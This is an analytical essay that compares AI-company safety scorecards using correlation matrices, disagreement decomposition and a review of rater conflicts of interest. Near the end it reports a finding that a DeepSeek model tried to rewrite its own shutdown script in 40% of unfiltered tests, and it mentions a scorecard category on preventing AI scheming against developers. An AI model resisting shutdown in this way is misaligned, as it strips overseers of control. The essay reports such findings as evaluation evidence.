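Two scorecards may rank AI companies in the same order because both measure how careful the companies are, or only because both give top scores to the same three famous companies. Comparing overall rankings can't distinguish these explanations, but comparing scores on several distinct qualities sometimes can, and psychologists have had a method for this since 1959.

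### How well the overall rankings match

The table below ranks six companies on five scorecards, with scores in brackets where available. The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2025 AI Safety Index is the best starting point because its panel finished grading on 9 July 2025, four days before the date of the AI Lab Watch scores used here and in the same month as a round of SaferAI ratings. The fourth scorecard, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), rates what companies disclose. The fifth is the study of White House commitments by Wang and colleagues.

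| Company | AI Safety Index | AI Lab Watch | SaferAI | Transparency Index | White House study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 (2.64) | 1 (27%) | 1 (35%) | 1 | 2 (80%) |
| OpenAI | 2 (2.10) | 3 (17%) | 2 (33%) | 3 | 1 (83%) |
| Google DeepMind | 3 (1.76) | 2 (21%) | 4 (20%) | 2 | 3 (77%) |
| xAI | 4 (1.23) | 5 (3%) | 5 (18%) | 6 | Not covered |
| Meta | 5 (1.06) | 4 (5%) | 3 (22%) | 5 | 4 (67%) |
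| DeepSeek | 6 (0.37) | 6 (1%) | Not covered | 4 | Not covered |

To compare two scorecards, we rank only the companies that appear in both, then compute Spearman's rho. For the AI Safety Index and AI Lab Watch, the rank differences are 0, −1, 1, −1, 1 and 0. Their squares add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/210 ≈ 0.89. The last column gives the chance that a random order would match the AI Safety Index at least as well.

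| Compared with the AI Safety Index | Companies | Σd² | ρ | Chance of a match this good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Lab Watch | 6 | 4 | 0.89 | 2% |
| SaferAI | 5 | 6 | 0.70 | 12% |
| Transparency Index | 6 | 10 | 0.71 | 7% |
| White House study | 4 | 2 | 0.80 | 17% |

All four correlations look respectable, but only the one with AI Lab Watch would be unusual for a random order.

Even that correlation comes mostly from the gap between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and the other three companies. If a scorecard had the same top three as the AI Safety Index but ordered the companies at random within each half, ρ would average 0.77 and would be 0.89 or higher a quarter of the time. The Transparency Index also has the same top three, and its correlation is still 0.71 even though it reverses the order of the bottom three.

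SaferAI's ratings don't show the same gap. Meta scored 22%, ahead of Google DeepMind and up from 14% a year earlier, according to MLex's *AI companies’ risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025).

The scorecards also rank the leading labs differently. The AI Safety Index and SaferAI put Anthropic first, then OpenAI, then Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch and the Transparency Index put Google DeepMind ahead of OpenAI, and the White House study puts OpenAI ahead of Anthropic. A culture survey that put OpenAI above Google DeepMind would agree with three of the five scorecards, but a researcher could cite the other two to support the opposite order.

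With so few companies, swapping two of them in the ranking can change the correlations a lot. The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 edition ranks these six in the same order as the Summer 2025 edition, except that Meta and xAI have changed places. Using the newer edition raises the correlation with SaferAI's July 2025 ratings from 0.70 to 0.90, and the correlations with AI Lab Watch and the Transparency Index rise to 0.94 and 0.77. The dates match less well with the newer edition, so the higher correlations can't be evidence that the scorecards were measuring the same thing in mid-2025.

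A more basic problem is that scores from AI Lab Watch, which rates preparation for extreme risks, correlate at 0.83 with scores from the Transparency Index, which rates disclosure. IBM has the highest transparency score, at 95 out of 100. If scorecards on different subjects agree about as well as scorecards on similar subjects, their agreement is weak evidence of what any of them measures.

### Campbell and Fiske's matrix

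Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treat every score as a combination of a *trait*, the quality someone wants to measure, and a *method*, the way of measuring it. A score can be high because the trait is strong or because of something about the method, such as a generous rater. With only one trait and one method, nobody can tell which. They therefore propose measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and correlating all the scores with one another.

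This produces four kinds of correlation. The examples below use a hypothetical staff survey and set of interviews that each cover speaking up about safety and satisfaction with pay. The last column gives values for one trait in a data set that Campbell and Fiske made up to illustrate the method.

| Correlation between | Example | Artificial value |
|---|---|---|
| Same trait, same method (reliability) | Two halves of the survey's questions on speaking up | 0.89 |
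| Same trait, different methods (validity) | Survey and interviews, both on speaking up | 0.57 |
| Different traits, same method | Survey on speaking up and survey on pay | 0.51 |
| Different traits, different methods | Survey on speaking up and interviews on pay | 0.22 |

Campbell and Fiske then apply four tests:

1. The same-trait correlations between methods should be clearly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing.
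2. Each of them should be higher than the correlations between that measure and measures that share neither its trait nor its method.
3. Each should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method.
4. The traits should be related to each other in the same pattern whichever methods are used.

The first tests convergent validity, and the other three test discriminant validity. Campbell and Fiske found that published measures often failed the second, though it may look too obvious to need stating. Most measures they reviewed also failed the third. In the artificial example, 0.57 is only just above 0.51. The correlation between the two traits drops from 0.51 to 0.22 when the method changes, which shows how much of it came from measuring both traits in the same way.

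One of their real examples shows what a halo effect looks like in such a matrix. A researcher named Mayo had peer ratings and objective measures of intelligence and effort for 166 people. The objective measures of the two traits were almost unrelated (0.10), but the peer ratings correlated at 0.66. Peer ratings of intelligence correlated at 0.46 with both the objective measure of intelligence and the objective measure of effort. Anyone who had seen only the correlation with measured intelligence would have thought that peers were fairly good judges of intelligence.

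This test works best when the methods of measurement are independent. If they overlap, every correlation between them rises, including those between different traits. Campbell and Fiske say a researcher can then judge only *relative* validity, meaning how far the same-trait correlations exceed the others. This limit applies to scorecards that rely on the same public evidence.

The original tests also have statistical weaknesses. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, point out that the tests use raw correlations, which mix real differences with measurement error, and don't check for statistical significance. Their replacement estimates each trait from several questions, corrects for error and tests each comparison formally. They demonstrate it on data from 18,047 students, which suggests how far a comparison of six companies falls short of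 current standards.

### A matrix for six companies

The AI Safety Index and AI Lab Watch both score risk assessment and information sharing separately, so these two categories can serve as the two traits and the scorecards as the two methods. The grades below come from the Winter 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, and the percentages come from AI Lab Watch in July 2025. Ranks are in brackets, with ties averaged.

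| Company | Risk assessment: AI Safety Index | Risk assessment: AI Lab Watch | Information sharing: AI Safety Index | Information sharing: AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B (1.5) | 44% (1) | A- (1) | 35% (1) |
| OpenAI | B (1.5) | 32% (2) | B (2) | 32% (2) |
| Google DeepMind | C+ (3) | 29% (3) | C (3.5) | 13% (4) |
| xAI | D (5) | 1% (4.5) | C (3.5) | 28% (3) |
| Meta | D (5) | 1% (4.5) | D- (6) | 0% (5.5) |
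| DeepSeek | D (5) | 0% (6) | C- (5) | 0% (5.5) |

Because of the ties, we need an ordinary correlation on the ranks. The average rank is 3.5. For each company, subtract 3.5 from both ranks and multiply the results, then add up the products. For risk assessment this gives

5 + 3 + 0.25 + 1.5 + 1.5 + 3.75 = 15

Then divide by the square root of the product of the two columns' sums of squares, which are 15 and 17:

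15 / √(15 × 17) ≈ 0.94

For information sharing, the products add up to 16.5 and both sums of squares are 17, so the correlation is 16.5/17 ≈ 0.97. The same steps give the other four values.

| | Risk assessment: AI Safety Index | Information sharing: AI Safety Index | Risk assessment: AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing: AI Safety Index | 0.88 | | |
| Risk assessment: AI Lab Watch | **0.94** | 0.87 | |
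| Information sharing: AI Lab Watch | 0.81 | **0.97** | 0.87 |

The same-trait correlations, in bold, are higher than the other four, so the scorecards pass the first three tests. The fourth doesn't apply because two traits have only one relationship between them, which can't form a pattern. Neither scorecard has published reliabilities.

### Why passing means so little here

The narrowest margin is 0.06, between correlations of 0.94 and 0.88. With six companies, the rough 95% confidence intervals are 0.54 to 0.99 for the 0.94 correlation and about 0 to 0.98 for the lowest, 0.81, so the data are compatible with almost any ordering of the six correlations.

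The pass also depends entirely on xAI. Both scorecards rank xAI higher on information sharing than on risk assessment, and this is the main difference between the two traits. If we drop xAI and rank the other five labs again, the ratings fail the second test, because the AI Safety Index's risk assessment grades correlate slightly more with AI Lab Watch's information sharing scores (0.97) than with its risk assessment scores (0.95).

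The result also depends on the edition. With the Summer 2025 grades, which are much closer in date to the AI Lab Watch scores, the AI Safety Index's information sharing grades correlate at 0.88 with AI Lab Watch's information sharing scores but at 0.97 with its risk assessment scores. One reason is that the panel gave Google DeepMind a B for information sharing that summer, the same as OpenAI, but only a C in the winter. The Summer 2026 grades fail the test in the same way, by a wider margin (0.74 against 0.97). Only the Winter 2025 edition passes out of the last three, so reporting it alone would be misleading.

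Even if the pass were solid, the correlations between different traits would still be very high, averaging 0.86 compared with 0.96 for the same trait. Dividing the first average by the second gives a crude estimate that about nine-tenths of the agreement on either trait could come from something the two traits share. This shared part could be real, since a company that tests its models thoroughly has more to publish, but it could equally be a halo effect, where raters' overall impression of a company influences their ratings of both traits.

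The two teams could produce a matrix much like the one above without looking closely at how any company assesses risk. This would happen if both thought of Anthropic and OpenAI as careful, Google DeepMind as fairly careful and the others as careless, marked every category accordingly, and also knew that xAI is more open than its reputation suggests.

A halo confined to one scorecard would be easier to spot, because it would raise the correlations between traits within that scorecard but not across the two. Here the correlations average 0.87 within a scorecard and 0.84 across the two, a negligible difference. But if both teams share the same impression of each company, that impression raises all of these correlations together, and we can't detect it from the matrix. Campbell and Fiske met this problem in a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge, where a general factor accounted for an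 estimated 61% of the systematic variation. They concluded that nobody could interpret that factor without adding methods and traits that differed more from one another.

The correlations are high enough to be a reason for caution. In a study of 124 trainee psychologists, Campbell and Fiske compared the trainees' self-ratings with ratings by teammates who had lived with them for six days. For the four traits that came out best, the correlations were between 0.31 and 0.46. AI companies may differ from one another more than trainee psychologists do, but correlations of 0.94 and 0.97 are still more like what we would expect from two readings of the same material than from two independent methods.

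### What a matrix for culture would need

No such matrix is possible for safety culture yet, because at most one scorecard scores it separately. The AI Safety Index has no separate grade for reporting culture, and none of AI Lab Watch's seven categories concerns culture. The closest item in the Transparency Index is whether a company discloses a whistleblower protection policy. SaferAI scores culture separately, but its scores rate the wording of a document.

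The smallest useful matrix would have two traits, each measured by two methods at the same companies over the same period. The Future of Life Institute could supply one column with little extra work by asking its reviewers for a separate grade on reporting culture, and a staff survey could supply another.

The choice of second trait affects how informative the test is. Satisfaction with pay would make the test easy to pass, because few people would confuse it with safety culture. Openness towards the public would make it harder and more informative, because outside raters could easily mistake an open company for one where staff can raise concerns.

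Different people should also score the two traits. In one study that Campbell and Fiske discuss, the same observers rated group members on both popularity and expansiveness (a tendency to like many others), and their ratings of the two traits correlated at 0.84. When the researcher derived the two traits from separate tasks that the group members did, the correlation was 0.47 for their judgements of others and 0.32 for their judgements of themselves. Panel members who grade each company on openness and then immediately on reporting culture will probably also produce highly correlated grades.

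The researcher could easily estimate the reliability of both measures by correlating one half of the survey's questions with the other and asking the institute how closely its reviewers agreed. Without these figures, a low correlation between the survey and the panel's ratings could mean that they measure different things or only that one of them is noisy.

The small number of companies is the hardest obstacle. Suppose the true correlation is 0.5 for the same trait and 0.3 for different traits, which would be a decent result by the standards of other fields. A standard approximation, which treats the two correlations as independent, suggests that a researcher would need about 275 companies for an 80% chance of telling them apart. There aren't that many frontier AI companies, but they might contain 275 teams, and safety climate does vary between groups in the same organisation. An outside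 panel can't grade individual teams, though, so the second method would need people with inside access, such as embedded assessors (outside evaluators who work with a company's staff and internal material over a long period). Teams at the same company also share managers and rules, so 275 teams would provide less information than 275 separate companies.

Even with a good matrix, people could still disagree about what counts as a method. Marsh and colleagues note that the matrix's second dimension, such as who does the rating, may be of interest in its own right. If staff and outsiders rate a company's culture differently, one group may be wrong, or staff may be describing their own teams while outsiders are judging the executives.

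### Taking a disagreement apart

The most developed method for finding out why two scorecards disagree comes from research on ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance, which investors use to choose shares. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ESG ratings of the same 924 firms. Correlations between the agencies' overall ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, whereas credit ratings from different agencies correlate at 0.99. Agreement was lowest on governance, with an average correlation of 0.30.

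Berg and colleagues divide disagreement into three parts:

- **Scope:** one agency counts something that another leaves out, such as lobbying.
- **Measurement:** both rate the same thing but do it differently. For example, one might judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by court cases.
- **Weight:** both rate the same things but disagree about their importance.

To separate differences in scope, measurement and weight, they sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and calculated each agency's score in every category. They then used regression to estimate the weight each agency gave each category. Ratings rebuilt from these scores and weights explained 79% to 99% of the variation in the original ratings, so the rebuilt ratings were close enough to compare. They attributed a difference to scope if it came from a category only one agency used, and to measurement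 if it remained when both agencies had the same categories and weights. They attributed the rest to weight.

On average, measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for 6%, but the share due to scope ranged from 12% for one pair of agencies to 81% for another. Berg and colleagues also found a halo effect, which explained 15% of the variation in category scores after they controlled for the firm and the category.

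Six AI companies are too few for those regressions, but because AI Lab Watch publishes its weights, we can apply the same logic by hand to one disagreement. In summer 2025, AI Lab Watch scored Google DeepMind above OpenAI (21% to 17%), while the AI Safety Index scored OpenAI above Google DeepMind (2.10 to 1.76).

The AI Safety Index's existential safety domain covers companies' plans, internal monitoring and safety research. It most closely matches a combination of three AI Lab Watch categories, which cover planning, boosting safety research and preventing AI systems from scheming against their developers. This matching is a judgement, and others might match the categories differently.

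| Subject | AI Lab Watch weight | Points added to Google DeepMind's lead in AI Lab Watch | AI Safety Index grades (Google DeepMind, OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | −0.8 | C-, C |
| Information sharing | 8% | −1.5 | B, B |
| Existential safety, or planning, research and scheming | 41% | +5.5 | D-, F |
| Misuse prevention and security | 24% | +0.5 | No separate domain |
| Current harms | None | None | C+, B |
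| Safety frameworks | None | None | D+, C |
| Governance and accountability | None | None | D, C- |

The points add up to about 3.6, which matches the published gap of 4 after rounding.

OpenAI's lead in the AI Safety Index comes almost entirely from scope. On the three subjects that both scorecards cover, the index's grades nearly cancel out. In each of the three domains that AI Lab Watch leaves out, OpenAI is two steps ahead on the letter scale. Those steps are worth about 0.35 points overall, and the whole gap between the companies is 0.34. (Letter grades hide part of each score, so the split is approximate.)

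Google DeepMind's lead in AI Lab Watch depends on how the categories are weighted. The three categories on planning, research and scheming make up 41% of AI Lab Watch's total score, while existential safety makes up only a sixth of the AI Safety Index. If AI Lab Watch gave equal weight to the three shared subjects and ignored everything else, OpenAI would lead by 26% to 23%.

Differences in measurement don't explain the reversal. Both scorecards favour OpenAI on risk assessment and Google DeepMind on existential safety. They differ on information sharing, where AI Lab Watch puts OpenAI far ahead and the index puts the two companies level, but that difference narrows Google DeepMind's overall lead in AI Lab Watch. In the ESG ratings, by contrast, measurement mattered most and weight hardly at all. One pair of companies can't show whether the pattern here is typical of AI scorecards.

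One of the domains that puts OpenAI ahead is governance and accountability, which includes reporting culture. AI Lab Watch, which ranks Google DeepMind above OpenAI, has no equivalent. If a staff survey also rated Google DeepMind's culture above OpenAI's, the match would be a coincidence or the result of something other than culture.

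## Checking the raters' independence, funding and advocacy

Two raters can also disagree because of who pays them, what they campaign for or whom they know. These influences are another source of criterion contamination, and they come in four main kinds:

- **Money from a rated company or its investors.** This gives a rater a reason to grade that company generously and perhaps its rivals harshly.
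- **Money from donors with a stake in the outcome.** The direction depends on the donor. Someone who has invested in a lab gains from a high grade for it, while someone who wants strict laws gains from low grades for everyone.
- **A public campaign position.** A group that campaigns for regulation has a stronger case if companies do badly. It may also give extra credit to companies that support its proposals.
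- **Personal and career ties.** Friendship, joint research or the hope of a job would tend to raise a grade. A lawsuit or a bitter departure would tend to lower it, although former employees may also own shares.

A bias that affects every company equally distorts a ranking less than one that affects a single company. If reviewers took half a point off everyone's grade, the levels would be wrong but Spearman's rho would not change. But if three reviewers graded each domain of the AI Safety Index and one of them marked OpenAI down by a full letter in all six, OpenAI's overall score would fall by 0.33, which would have put it behind Google DeepMind in the Summer 2026 edition.

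A tie does not prove bias. Some people campaign against AI companies because of what they learned by studying them.

### The Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page states that the institute takes no money from governments, large technology companies or companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, including Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. This rules out the most obvious conflict of interest. Musk funded the institute's first grant programme shortly after its founding in 2014, long before he started xAI. Since xAI received an F, it's hard to see any remaining goodwill from that funding in its grade.

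The Future of Life Institute's largest donor is Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. InfluenceWatch, a website that tracks the funding of advocacy groups, values his donation at $665.8 million. Part of the gift serves as an endowment, so the institute has little need to please new donors. An earlier version of the institute's *Finances* page lists $85,000 in income from individual and new donors in 2024, against $17 million in spending.

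Buterin, a donor to the institute, has no role in its decisions and dislikes some of them. According to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety*, he warned that big political campaigns on AI safety could lead to authoritarian outcomes or a global backlash. His public criticism suggests that he does not control the institute.

Jaan Tallinn co-founded the institute, has donated to it and serves as a director. Fortune (2020) describes him as an early investor in DeepMind, which Google later bought. He also led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. The institute's earlier finances page named him as the one donor who influences its positions. The current page describes him as one of five directors, all under the same conflict-of-interest policy, but doesn't list his investments. If he still owns Anthropic shares, he would gain from a good grade for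 the company. But reviewers set the grades, so a director could influence the grades only indirectly, for example through the choice of indicators or reviewers.

The Future of Life Institute's campaigning is probably a bigger concern than its funding. It organised the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. It spent $5.8 million on media and outreach in 2025. It also filed a brief in the *New York Times* case against OpenAI, according to its November 2026 newsletter.

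The people behind the index use it to argue for regulation. Interviewed for *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026), the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, called for binding safety standards for every company. Sabina Nong, who led the collection of evidence, called corporate self-governance inadequate. Months of reading about broken promises could lead anyone to that view, but low grades also help the institute make its case. The likely bias is therefore towards low grades for every company, which is another reason not to use the index for claims about *level*.

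### The review panel

The Future of Life Institute says it selected reviewers for their expertise and "absence of conflicts of interest". Its description of the grading process doesn't define a conflict, and the reviewers' biographies list their jobs and honours but not their funding or shareholdings.

The rule does not exclude advocates. Sneha Revanur leads Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation, and David Krueger founded Evitable, a non-profit concerned with AI risk. When the institute published the Summer 2026 results, it quoted Krueger calling the companies' lack of progress on credible safety plans "scandalous".

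The rule also did not exclude someone who had recently testified in court for a rated company's opponent. eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s ‘Tension’ Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026) reports that Stuart Russell appeared as an expert witness for Musk in his case against OpenAI on 4 May 2026. The institute sent out the grading sheets 30 days later.

The published grades show no obvious sign that this mattered. OpenAI came second overall, and Musk's company got a failing grade. But the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether Russell graded OpenAI or whether he was harsher than his colleagues. The institute could avoid the question by having reviewers skip a company if they have recently helped its opponent in court.

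Axios objects more broadly that several panel members share significant concerns about advanced AI. The institute sought reviewers from a range of specialities and countries, but it doesn't mention seeking a range of views on how dangerous AI is. Close agreement among its reviewers could therefore come from a shared outlook.

Such a panel can reasonably be defended. People who have spent years studying AI safety are likely to be worried about it, and a reviewer who thought existential risk was imaginary would struggle to grade companies on existential safety. The defence is weaker for governance and accountability, because an employment lawyer or a former nuclear inspector with no opinion about superintelligence could judge whether staff can report problems.

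### Two indicators about the institute's own projects

Two of the ten indicators in the index's information-sharing domain involve the institute itself. One records whether a company answered the index's survey, and the other whether it endorsed the Superintelligence Statement. The institute found that six current staff at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI had signed the statement, but none of those companies' leaders had. Z.ai's chief executive had signed, and the other five companies had no signatories.

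Survey answers give outsiders information they could not otherwise get, so credit for answering is easy to defend in a domain about sharing information. Credit for endorsing the statement is harder to defend, because a company could be completely open about its risks and still oppose a ban.

If a reviewer weighted all ten indicators equally, going from an F to an A on both of these indicators would raise a company's domain grade by 0.8 and its overall score by 0.13. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are the only companies with overall scores less than 0.13 apart, and they differ by 0.01. Z.ai did well on both indicators and Alibaba Cloud did well on neither, so the indicators could account for Z.ai's lead.

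Reviewers can choose their own weights, however, so a safer test is to drop the whole domain. If *S* is a company's overall score and *I* is its information-sharing score, the average of the other five domains is

(6S − I) / 5

The institute publishes *I* only as a letter grade, but each grade covers a known range of scores. Anthropic's B+ covers scores from 3.3 to just under 3.7, so Anthropic's average without the domain is between (15.96 − 3.7)/5 = 2.45 and (15.96 − 3.3)/5 = 2.53.

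| Company | Overall score | Information-sharing grade | Average of the other five domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B+ | 2.45–2.53 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | B- | 2.14–2.20 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | B- | 1.81–1.87 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | 1.24–1.32 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D | 0.80–0.86 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D | 0.78–0.84 |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | 0.52–0.58 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D- | 0.36–0.42 |
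| Mistral | 0.33 | D- | 0.20–0.26 |

The order stays the same, except that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are now too close to rank. A cruder test, which converts each letter grade to a number and averages them, puts Alibaba Cloud ahead by 0.62 to 0.48. But it also does so with all six domains included (0.68 to 0.57), so the swap comes from rounding, not from the missing domain.

No company would score higher without the information-sharing domain, and Google DeepMind's overall grade would fall from C to C-. By including the domain, the institute therefore makes companies look slightly better, even if the two indicators slightly lower some companies' scores.

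The test can't detect a bias that affects every domain, such as a panel that is harsh on all companies or distrusts one company. It also doesn't remove any influence the survey answers had on the other five domains.

It also doesn't address the choice of domains. Existential safety makes up a sixth of the score, although the institute acknowledges that leading governance frameworks don't explicitly cover it. Dropping that domain as well would still leave the top four in the same order. But to find out whether the grades depend on the panel's outlook, a researcher would need to give the same evidence to reviewers with different views.

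### SaferAI, the Midas Project and the university teams

SaferAI has a professional stake in its own criteria, which the AI Safety Index also uses, because it would gain influence if they became a standard. This stake could bias ratings in favour of companies whose frameworks use SaferAI's vocabulary, whether or not their engineers behave differently.

The Midas Project, which runs the Seoul Commitment Tracker, is openly a watchdog. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, has publicly criticised Anthropic and the wider industry. Watchdogs get more attention for finding broken promises than for confirming kept ones, so the likely bias is towards reading ambiguous promises strictly. This bias could easily affect judgments of whether a company's safety framework is good enough, but is unlikely to affect the record of whether the company has published one.

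The Stanford-led teams behind the White House study and the Foundation Model Transparency Index are more likely to have career ties to AI companies. Students may want jobs there, and their supervisors may want funding or access to models. Those hopes would tend to raise scores. Such ties differ between authors, so a researcher should ask each author about them instead of relying on the university's reputation. The researcher should also check each rater's funding, since a non-profit or academic rater can still have a donor with an interest in the result.

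A rater's independence matters less when readers who suspect bias can rescore the same material, as they can with SaferAI's ratings and the White House study. Readers of the AI Safety Index can check the evidence but not how each reviewer used it.

### Critics, companies and watchdogs

Mistral told Axios that the index's approach penalises open-source efforts like its own. Mistral publishes its models' weights, which lets customers modify the models and add their own safety controls. It also argued that open models are a check on a few companies deciding in private what counts as safe for everyone else.

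The complaint has some basis, because one indicator covers protections that stop users from training away a model's safeguards, and such removal is much harder to prevent once the weights are public. But openness does not explain why Mistral has no public whistleblowing policy, and xAI, which Krishan describes as a closed lab, also failed. Mistral has a commercial interest in this argument, and the institute has a political interest in its grades.

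Other critics focus on money. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026), the founder of the Midas Project, describes online accusations that groups warning about AI are running a paid influence campaign. Some accusers believe the campaign is meant to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Johnston accepts that many of the accused groups are well funded and that powerful interest groups deserve scepticism, but replies that industry insiders and political groups are promoting the accusations for their own reasons.

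Even if both sides are right about each other's motives, that does not show whether a particular score is wrong. A critic who thinks donors influenced a score should point to the evidence that the raters ignored or misread. Raters can make this easier by naming their donors and publishing the reasons for their scores.

Companies can also put legal pressure on their critics. In 2025, during its litigation with Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several non-profits that had criticised it, including the Midas Project and Revanur's group, Encode. OpenAI said it had legitimate questions about who was funding its opponents and whether they were working with Musk. Both groups denied that Musk funded them and called the subpoenas an attempt to intimidate critics.

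OpenAI's question was fair to ask of any rater, but answering a subpoena is expensive for a small group. A rater may soften its next rating if it fears legal bills, or rate more harshly if it feels bullied. Researchers should therefore record legal disputes between raters and companies, even when the company's demand was reasonable.

### The November 2026 statement about Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety and a broad coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accused Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. They concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The statement had more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

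Some of the signatories also produce the ratings that put Anthropic first. Krueger, who sits on the index's panel, signed, as did the Future of Life Institute's chair and president. Johnston also signed, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that these groups exist to entrench Anthropic.

The two verdicts are compatible. The index gave Anthropic the best grade of nine companies, but only a C+, with a D+ for existential safety. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat on its safety framework had undermined frameworks across the industry. A few weeks before the statement, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, similarly called Anthropic's culture "relatively strong (but I think still inadequate)".

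Yes-or-no verdicts also depend on how high a score each expert requires. Two experts who both give a company 2.7 out of 4 will reach opposite verdicts if one thinks 2.5 is safe enough and the other wants 3.5. Researchers should ask for scores or comparisons as well as a yes-or-no judgement. A statement about one company can't serve as a criterion for ranking several, particularly when the statement's organisers chose that company partly for its safety branding and share sale.

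The organisers' ties could bias them for or against Anthropic. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, became an adviser to Anthropic's rival xAI in 2023, with a symbolic $1 salary and no equity, according to SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025). One of xAI's co-founders also signed the statement. But VentureBeat reported in 2023 that over 90% of the center's funding came through Open Philanthropy, which Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna ran. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, so the funding alone might have suggested that the center would go easy on the company.

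The statement could affect later ratings. Experts who have publicly called Anthropic unsafe may find it awkward to give it a high grade, and other raters will have read the news. If Anthropic's grade falls in the next edition of the index, a researcher with access to the individual grades should compare signatories with non-signatories before attributing the fall to a change at the company.

### A disclosure form for raters

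A researcher should collect these answers and decide what to do with them before anyone sees the evidence. A sensible rule would bar raters from grading any company with which they have a financial tie or a recent legal dispute. Campaigners could stay on the panel, and the researcher could report the results both with and without their scores.

1. In the past five years, have you or your organisation received money, computing credits or special model access from any company on this list?
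2. Do you or your close family own shares in any of them, or in a fund that does?
3. Who were your organisation's largest donors over the past three years, and do you know of any investments they have in AI companies?
4. Which AI laws, bans or public statements have you supported or opposed, including any about a single company?
5. Have you testified, filed a brief, or sent or received a legal demand in a dispute involving any of these companies?
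6. Have you worked for any of them, applied for a job there in the past two years, or had a close friend or relative on the staff?
7. Which other ratings of these companies have you worked on, advised or supplied with evidence?
8. Before reading the evidence, how would you rank these companies' safety cultures, and how confident are you?

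## Comparing Chinese and Western labs when they disclose different things

Reviewers with no stake in the result can still misjudge companies if some publish much more than others. In the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, the three Chinese companies (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek) rank fifth, sixth and eighth out of nine, and much of the case against them is based on the absence of documents reviewers could assess.

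### How a missing document becomes a low score

The index's grading sheet for risk assessment covers what each company has disclosed about tests for dangerous capabilities. For DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, the entries on biological, chemical and cyber risks are just "Not Mentioned". Z.ai's entry records that the company released the same version of its model that it had tested, but gives no details of the tests. All four companies got an F in this domain.

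An F here could mean that a company ran no tests, or that it ran them and kept the results private. The law may require it to report to a regulator rather than the public, publishing such results may be unusual in its home market, or a small company may have nobody to write them up. The company's documents may also be in a language the scorers don't read. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own transparency reports scored considerably higher than others, and concluded that scores depend heavily on effort.

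A lab's disclosures can change within months, as DeepSeek's did in 2026. The Future of Life Institute found no safety framework from the company by June 2026 and gave it an F. On 3 December, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of a risk policy. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) lists the four risks the policy covers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek will test each model without its online safety filters before releasing the weights, and an ethics committee must approve the release of its more capable models.

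In the Chinese-language article *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, 刘 (2026) reports that the committee's members come from management and the product team as well as from safety and legal, a detail that ChinaTechNews leaves out. This matters to a culture researcher because people who want a launch may help decide whether it goes ahead.

We can't tell from the summary whether DeepSeek had already followed similar rules for months or wrote them in response to criticism. About a week earlier, the safety organisation Concordia AI had reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the filters. Either way, reviewers would probably now give DeepSeek more than an F for safety frameworks, even if nothing has changed for its staff.

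### What Chinese rules require, and who sees the results

The Future of Life Institute briefs its reviewers on Chinese regulation. The main national rules require companies to file their algorithms with regulators, assess security before launch, label AI-generated content and record where their training data came from. Penalties include fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, and removal from app stores. Companies therefore have strong reasons to do this work, but they do it mainly for the regulator, so a company could complete a long security assessment without publishing anything for outside reviewers to read.

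Technical standards supply the detail. The standard for security assessments, GB/T 45654-2025, is officially a recommendation, but regulators use it to judge whether a company has met its binding duties. Most of these standards come from a committee called TC260. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explains that the internet regulator has been relying on TC260's regular framework updates instead of rushing out new binding laws. The revised Cybersecurity Law has a clause on AI, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that it adds no new legal requirements. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* dates TC260's latest framework, version 3.0, to September 2026, which was too late for the summer index.

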